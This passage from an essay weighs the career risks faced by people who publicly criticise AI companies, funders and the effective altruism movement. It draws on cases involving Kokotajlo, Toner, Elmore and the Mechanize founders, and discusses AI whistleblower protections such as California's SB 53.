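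These two needn't disagree. The first compares honest people with liars, and a person can avoid lying for an entire career by never raising anything awkward. The second is about candour, and mostly about a hostile public reacting to views on subjects such as religion or feminism, so it is little evidence of how AI safety employers treat their critics. Other contributors recommend tact, and complain of contrarians who choose the most offensive wording and call it honesty. But one sees nothing wrong with not talking about things that might get you into trouble, and also warns that people stop confiding in anyone known for passing on negative information. So the advice does sometimes include staying silent, although 80,000 Hours presents these as individual opinions and not its own.

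In a follow-up to her blog post "EA Has A Lying Problem", Sarah Constantin (2017) quotes Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours making a related case for care with public criticism. Todd said that criticism is often extremely valuable but has downsides, and that in extreme cases organisations had been "destroyed by memorable criticism that turned out to be false or unfounded". He suggested talking to the organisation first, to check the facts, not to ask permission, as the charity evaluator GiveWell does with its reviews. Constantin summarises this as a high burden of proof. She withdrew her suggestion that Todd opposed criticism in general and apologised for exaggerating, but still disagreed with him. She argued that consulting an organisation takes work, and that if everyone did it, most of the discussion would come from people on friendly terms with those they were discussing.

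Todd is right that checking a factual claim with the organisation it concerns can prevent needless damage, and a reviewer at GiveWell risks little by doing so. Someone who hopes to work at the organisation risks much more, because they identify themselves as a critic to a possible employer before the criticism has done any good. Sending the questions through an intermediary would bring most of the benefit with less risk.

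The cooperative norms that 80,000 Hours recommends are compatible with dissent. Honesty doesn't require anyone to volunteer a criticism, but helpfulness calls for it, because a critic who gives up an expected 2 so that the field can gain 96 is being helpful. However, colleagues may consider only the norm of politeness and remember the critic for the drama.

### Asking colleagues first

The article that lists those norms also gives a more theoretical reason for restraint, the "unilateralist's curse", an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In his example, a group of scientists working on a vaccine accidentally creates an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

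The problem arises when any one person can take an action that affects everybody. Suppose ten people are considering a harmful project, and each has an independent 10% chance of mistaking it for a good one. The chance that at least one of them makes the mistake and goes ahead is about 65%. 80,000 Hours therefore advises people to discuss a risky project with informed colleagues, and to drop it if a significant minority still expects it to do significant harm, not just to be useless.

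The argument for giving colleagues a veto is weaker for criticism than for the recipe for a virus. Nobody can withdraw the recipe once it is published, but an organisation can answer a critic, and the critic can publish a correction, as Constantin did. Some harm will remain, because first impressions stick.

The veto also depends on what the colleagues fear. Suppose the criticism is good, and three objections out of ten count as a significant minority. If each colleague has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging the criticism harmful, they will block it about 7% of the time. If they all depend on the funder being criticized, and worry raises that chance to 40%, they will block it about 83% of the time. Asking more colleagues who depend on the funder makes a block even more likely. Cremer and Kemp consulted more than 20 reviewers, and some of the opposition they met was about money.

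Colleagues may also hide objections. *Positive Ratings, Hidden Concerns* (Tamme et al., 2026) studied a consulting firm whose staff filled in a survey and then discussed the same themes with an AI voice interviewer. In 20–41% of the 44 sessions, depending on which ratings counted as favourable, someone gave a favourable rating and later voiced a substantive concern. The sample was small and came from one firm, but the result suggests that a quick poll can miss what people think. Colleagues will probably raise too few objections when a powerful person asks them about a new project. They will probably also be too discouraging when a junior person asks about criticising someone powerful.

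80,000 Hours partly recognises this problem, warning that as people become more successful, others grow "more worried about criticising" them. It suggests that successful people seek out advisers who will stand up to them and set up processes that limit the role of their own judgement. A would-be critic could similarly consult some people whose income doesn't depend on the target, and ask objectors what harm they expect and to whom. Losing a grant would be a real cost to an objector's institute, but it wouldn't be evidence that the criticism is wrong.

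### The doctor who was right

The same article tells the story of Ignaz Semmelweis, who realised in 1847 that doctors could save patients by cleaning their hands. Infections on his unit fell sharply. But after miscommunications and political conflicts in the hospital system, colleagues came to regard him as a crank, the hospital demoted him, and doctors abandoned the practice. Thousands of patients died over the following decades before other researchers proved him right. 80,000 Hours concludes that the medical establishment might have accepted the idea sooner if he had worked harder to communicate clearly and maintain good relationships.

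That may be true, and someone in his position could use the advice. But his colleagues could see the infection rate. By the article's account, they let a quarrel with him decide whether they washed their hands, and their patients were harmed as a result. A hospital that judged the practice by its results would have kept it however tiresome Semmelweis was, and would also have protected patients from charming doctors who were wrong. Telling newcomers to be tactful does nothing to change how organisations judge ideas. The people who run those organisations and hand out grants are better placed to change that than anyone reading a career guide for the first time.

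## What has happened to people who criticised in public?

If the Washington warning about burnt bridges holds in AI safety, people who fell out publicly with an employer, a board or a funder should have had trouble finding work afterwards. A few cases are documented well enough to check. They are far too few to estimate a rate, but they show which relationships ended and what people lost as a result.

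### Daniel Kokotajlo and OpenAI's exit papers

Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, writing that he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence. When he left, OpenAI asked him to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that bars the signer from criticising a current or former employer. Companies often offer departing staff extra money to sign. OpenAI instead threatened to take away employees' vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, if they didn't sign.

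According to Kelsey Piper's original report in Vox, quoted by Futurism, the promise lasted for life, even admitting that the agreement existed would violate it, and the equity was likely worth millions of dollars. One former employee declined to sign and consulted a lawyer. Vox reported that OpenAI then switched to a different threat, telling him he could not take part in future tender events unless he signed. At these events, a private company arranges for staff to sell their equity. OpenAI's equity did not trade on a public market, so someone excluded from the events might have no way to sell it.

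Kokotajlo refused to sign. He estimated that the equity was about 85% of his family's net worth. He was giving up the money to be free to criticise OpenAI, but he still couldn't reveal its secrets because of the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined.

After the story broke in May 2024, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had never enforced the clause and that he hadn't known about it, as Getahun reported in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*. Within days, Vox obtained documents that cast doubt on his claim not to have known. According to Gizmodo, they showed that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers containing the equity terms. OpenAI then told former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel anyone's vested equity. It also promised to stop enforcing the non-disparagement terms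 and to remove them from its standard exit papers.

Kokotajlo apparently kept the equity, though he could not have known that he would. The secrecy clause made the threat more effective because people who had signed could not tell colleagues what had happened to them.

He now works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*. In November 2026 he was one of two guests on Patel's podcast *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). His break with OpenAI has probably helped him in this work. He was ready to lose most of what his family had, so it is harder to suspect him of speaking for money, though a forecaster who warns about AI companies might be suspected of seeking attention.

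### Helen Toner and the OpenAI board

Toner was a director of OpenAI and a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In October 2023 she and two colleagues published a paper at the center on how governments and companies can convince others of their intentions, for instance by accepting a loss. The paper contrasted Anthropic, which had held back its chatbot, with OpenAI, whose release of ChatGPT had pushed competitors to hurry. Altman objected that a director should not publish such criticism while federal regulators were investigating OpenAI.

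Toner says that Altman then misled other directors to try to remove her from the board. Altman says he disagrees with her recollection of events. In November 2023 the board fired him for not being consistently candid with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Toner lost her seat. A law firm that reviewed the episode for OpenAI concluded that trust between Altman and the board had broken down, and that worries about product safety had not caused the firing.

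It is impossible to say how much the paper alone harmed her professionally, because voting to dismiss a chief executive who then returns would end most working relationships, whatever the voter had published the month before.

Toner's other career continued. She testified at a Senate hearing on AI oversight in September 2024, and her Georgetown centre made her its interim executive director in 2025. In early 2026 she was a guest on the AI podcast The Cognitive Revolution, in *Approaching the AI Event Horizon?* Her employer did not depend on OpenAI's goodwill and had published the criticism itself.

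### Holly Elmore's break with effective altruism

Elmore runs PauseAI US, a nonprofit that campaigns for an international treaty to pause development of the most advanced AI. She came from the effective altruism movement and had worked for Rethink Priorities, a research group whose main client, by her account, was Open Philanthropy.

In June 2025 Holly Elmore complained of "a serious courage problem" in the movement, in *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes*, a thread she began on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022. She thought people were afraid to oppose AI companies because they might lose legitimacy and their place in an inner circle. Kokotajlo agreed with the gist and said he had struggled with courage himself, especially while at OpenAI. Chris Leong, another commenter, also thought many people lacked courage, particularly in AI governance, but doubted that shouting at them would help unless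 someone first sketched a realistic path for them to follow.

She later left the forum. In her farewell she called herself a hypocrite, because she had told others that they couldn't change AI companies from within while she was trying to change effective altruism from within. She wrote that people from the movement could work with PauseAI on PauseAI's terms. She also said she would not be friends with anyone employed at an AI company, though they could always contact her to pass on damaging information or get help leaving. One reader replied that they had given PauseAI $30,000, partly because of her earlier posts, and that it seemed unwise to dismiss people like them.

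How much her criticism has hurt Elmore is harder to establish. She says that funders in the movement turned down her grant applications because they disliked protests. In a 2026 interview with Shapira, *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom "Enablers" Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, she adds that the reasons Open Philanthropy gave her for not funding work on a pause made no sense to her. This is only her side, and a funder may simply think that campaigning for a pause is a poor use of money. She was already complaining of refused grants in June 2025, so the final break can't have caused those refusals.

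She still runs PauseAI US, and has moved from San Francisco to Washington to be nearer to elected officials. She doesn't need effective altruists to introduce her to those officials or to the voters who contact them, so falling out with the movement harms her less than it would harm a researcher who lives on its grants.

### Should people rebuke those who join AI companies?

Elmore also criticises individuals by name. When Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had worked at Open Philanthropy, announced in November 2025 that he was joining Anthropic, she called him a sellout. In his essay on the decision, he acknowledged a significant probability that the technology companies like Anthropic are building will destroy humanity's future.

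Her argument to Shapira is about incentives. Carlsmith set out the reasons against going, went anyway, and was congratulated. If people are praised for admitting to a problem, she argues, they can do what they already wanted to do and feel that they have dealt with the objections. A well-liked recruit also reassures current employees. Public disapproval makes joining less attractive and might prompt some employees to leave.

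This resembles the cooperative norm of being judicious, but people in AI safety don't agree that joining Anthropic breaks any norm, and many think a safety job there is a good way to reduce the danger. Someone who holds that view may learn from the rebuke only that Elmore is angry.

Rebukes can also affect who takes safety jobs at AI companies, because disapproval from AI safety people matters most to those who share their worries. If rebukes deter three of the most worried applicants and a company hires three less worried people instead, it has as many safety staff but less internal opposition. Elmore would not consider this much of a loss, because she thinks technical safety research is more likely to help companies make AI more capable than to make it safe. Much of the disagreement over rebukes is about whether safety work inside the companies does any good.

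Shapira, who belongs to PauseAI US and shares many of Elmore's views, objected to how readily she diagnosed people's motives. He suggested that recruits set conditions instead, such as the right to say publicly that they work at Anthropic and that somebody should stop it. If enough of them did this together, they would have some of the bargaining power of a union. Elmore replied that Anthropic had already dropped safety commitments that its supporters had once used to defend it.

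Elmore has also been rebuked. Before a protest at OpenAI in February 2024, she wrote in a press release that the company had changed its charter, when it had changed its usage policy. She corrected the mistake. Mikhail Samin, who attended the protest, still accused the organisers of misleading people about OpenAI's work with the Pentagon, and she took this as an accusation of bad faith. Samin said he was objecting to the final wording. Readers could compare that wording with the facts, but they have no similar way to check whether Carlsmith joined Anthropic out of weakness, as Elmore believes.

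### The researchers who left Epoch AI

In the Mechanize case, AI safety people criticised people who were moving away from the field. Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett had worked at the forecasting nonprofit Epoch AI. In April 2025 they launched Mechanize, a company that aims at "the full automation of the economy". Dyos reported in *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (2025) that Elmore told Besiroglu "You are a traitor" and that other people questioned Epoch's integrity. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *You Better Mechanize*, disagreed strongly with many of the founders' arguments but thought some of their points were excellent.

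The harshest accusation was that they had taken money meant for AI safety and used the results to speed AI up. Barnett denied it, saying that Mechanize had separate funding and would make no meaningful use of data or tools from his earlier jobs, and that, as far as he knew, no grant had required him to favour slower AI. His accuser then withdrew the claim that the funders had wanted to slow AI down, and said instead that they had wanted to understand AI progress to make AI safer.

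Leong made a more careful objection. Leong argued that a forecasting group benefits from hiring people who aren't worried about AI, because they correct the bias of those who are. But if the unworried then use what they learn to found AI companies, funders will become reluctant to pay for mixed teams. An Epoch employee answered that people will use their knowledge for whatever they think best, and that relying only on committed safety advocates would create an intellectual bubble. Both points seem right. Another commenter mentioned that governments restrict what officials may do for a time after leaving office. If the funders had proposed a similar restriction at the outset, the founders would have known what was expected of them and could have declined.

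The criticism did little visible harm to their business. Mechanize sells simulated workplaces to leading AI companies, which use them to train models on tasks such as fixing software. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Mechanize had raised $9.1 million and that Google was discussing a deal worth about $1.5 billion to license its technology and hire some of its staff. The Next Web's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* cautions that the $1.5 billion covers the whole arrangement and is not a purchase price. By November 2026 Erdil was a researcher at Google DeepMind.

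Not everyone in AI safety shunned the founders. They kept arguing with their critics, and in November 2025 Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu published *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, in which they complained that the AI safety community has no single standard argument to answer. A sponsor's notice in Patel's *Noam Brown* (2026) advertised an October panel with Erdil, Kokotajlo and Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director. Erdil also debated Kokotajlo in November at Patel's invitation, and Patel found that they agreed on much more than he had expected. The invitation is weak evidence of Erdil's standing because Patel is an investor in Mechanize, but Kokotajlo's willingness to debate Erdil is better evidence.

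### When a burnt bridge helps

In the earlier payoff example, everyone who heard about the cheating withdrew, but public criticism drives some people away and attracts others. Suppose eight of a critic's 20 future partners withdraw, and the critic loses 2 for each, or 16 in total. If six people who would otherwise never have heard of the critic now offer to cooperate, and each is worth 3, the critic gains 18 and ends up ahead by 2.

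Kokotajlo's readers and Elmore's supporters are partners of this new kind. Mechanize's investors and customers had their own reasons for backing it, and evidently didn't mind that AI safety people disapproved. A junior researcher who criticises a funder in a forum comment might lose the same 16 and gain nothing, because hardly anyone outside the field will read the comment.

### What protects a critic besides a good name?

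OpenAI changed its exit terms within about a week of Vox's first report, without a court order. Publicity can work quickly, but it depends on a journalist taking an interest. The law is supposed to protect people whose stories are less dramatic.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced AI models from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act. Roughly, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Employees can report to the state attorney general, to federal authorities or to people inside the company with the power to act. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel.

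The act protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks. It does not cover an engineer on another team, an applicant or someone funded by a grant, and it protects reports to the authorities, not public criticism. It would have done little for anyone in these cases, because Toner was a director, Elmore did not work for an AI company, and Kokotajlo voiced his loss of confidence in public, not to a regulator.

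The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, as Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, is broader. It would apply nationwide and protect people who report a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, even if the company has broken no law. Someone who suffered retaliation could seek reinstatement and back pay by complaining to the Labor Department and later going to court. According to Untold Mag, William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, had asked for this sort of protection at the September 2024 Senate hearing, along with a list of government contacts who would understand a technical warning. Toner testified that existing law was so vague that it discouraged people from coming forward.

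Both measures cover how an employer treats its own workers. Neither stops a different employer from leaving a critic out of a closed hiring round, or a funder from preferring another proposal, and the critic would usually have no evidence of the reason. Reinstatement also means returning to colleagues who may not want the person back. American securities law goes further by paying informants a share of the penalties, and between 2010 and 2023 its whistleblower programme brought in more than $4 billion. This reward can make up for jobs the informant is never offered, but only when there is a penalty to share.

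Some of the remaining help is informal. Perrigo argues in *How to Prepare for the AI Whistleblowers* that journalists can make whistleblowing less painful while the law remains inadequate. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, describes Psst.org, a nonprofit where insiders can deposit information and get help without becoming full whistleblowers. This addresses a common reason for delay, the hope that other worried colleagues will go first. Mark MacGann, who exposed misconduct at Uber, waited many months for this reason.

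### The people who are missing

Everyone described here was senior or already well known, or had money or employment from outside the circle they offended, which is partly why their cases are documented. Journalists are unlikely to report on a research assistant who questioned a grantmaker's strategy, heard nothing back from the next five applications and left the field. The research assistant may not know whether the criticism played any part.

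The missing cases could also make criticism look more dangerous than it is. Someone who disagrees with their employer in public and still works there three years later doesn't make the news either. To find out how risky criticism is, someone would have to follow a large number of junior critics, along with similar people who kept quiet, and see who was still in the field some years later. A survey of current staff would miss everyone who had left the field.
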